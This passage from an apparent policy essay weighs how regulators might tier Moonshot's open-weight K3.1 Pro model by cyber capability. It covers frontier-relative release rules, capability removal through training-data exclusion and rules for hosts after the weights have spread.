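Moonshot justifies the release by comparing the model with the frontier. Baptista reports that when the company introduced the model, it said it aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under the one-year line of Brundage and colleagues, the model would probably still count as frontier AI, so two rules defined relative to the frontier can give opposite answers. A rule that allows any open release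 slightly behind the leaders also sets no upper limit on danger, because the leaders keep improving.

The company also argues that open models help defenders, especially organisations with old software that few experts inspect. Baptista notes that this is a real benefit, but that central oversight becomes harder once copies spread. The benefit is a reason to help defenders get access, but it doesn't show that the trimmed version is safe enough for a lower tier.

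Under a fair test based on the select-agent exclusion for weakened strains, a developer could earn a lower tier by showing that the model's dangerous ability was much reduced and that outsiders would find it hard to restore. K3.1 Pro doesn't meet the first condition, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't address the second. Leaving data out of training may be a more lasting safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, since the model has less ability to unlock, but later training could still teach it some of what it missed.

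Regulators should still reward developers for removing an ability, because developers who get no credit have less reason to try. Regulators could review such a model faster or require less reporting on it while keeping it in the same tier. They could also ask every developer to publish the same comparison with and without the removed data. In this case, outsiders would have seen only that the new model was far better at hacking than K3 if the 90.5% figure had not been published.

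### What re-tiering can do after release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, moving it to a stricter tier can't remove their copies or restore its safeguards. The move can still let officials require companies that host the model for others to check customers and watch for attacks. Many users will depend on these companies because they can't run the largest models at home. K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

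A stricter tier could also apply to products built on the model and to the developer's next set of weights. Organisations could take it as a warning to repair their software before attackers use the new ability. None of this would stop a well-equipped group that runs its own copy in private, or a host in a country that ignores the list.

Rules for hosts would also become less effective as smaller models improved. If cyber ability follows the pattern Epoch AI found for general performance, a model that runs on a consumer graphics chip could match K3.1 Pro within about a year. Officials could then list the smaller model too, but people could run it on their own computers without a host.
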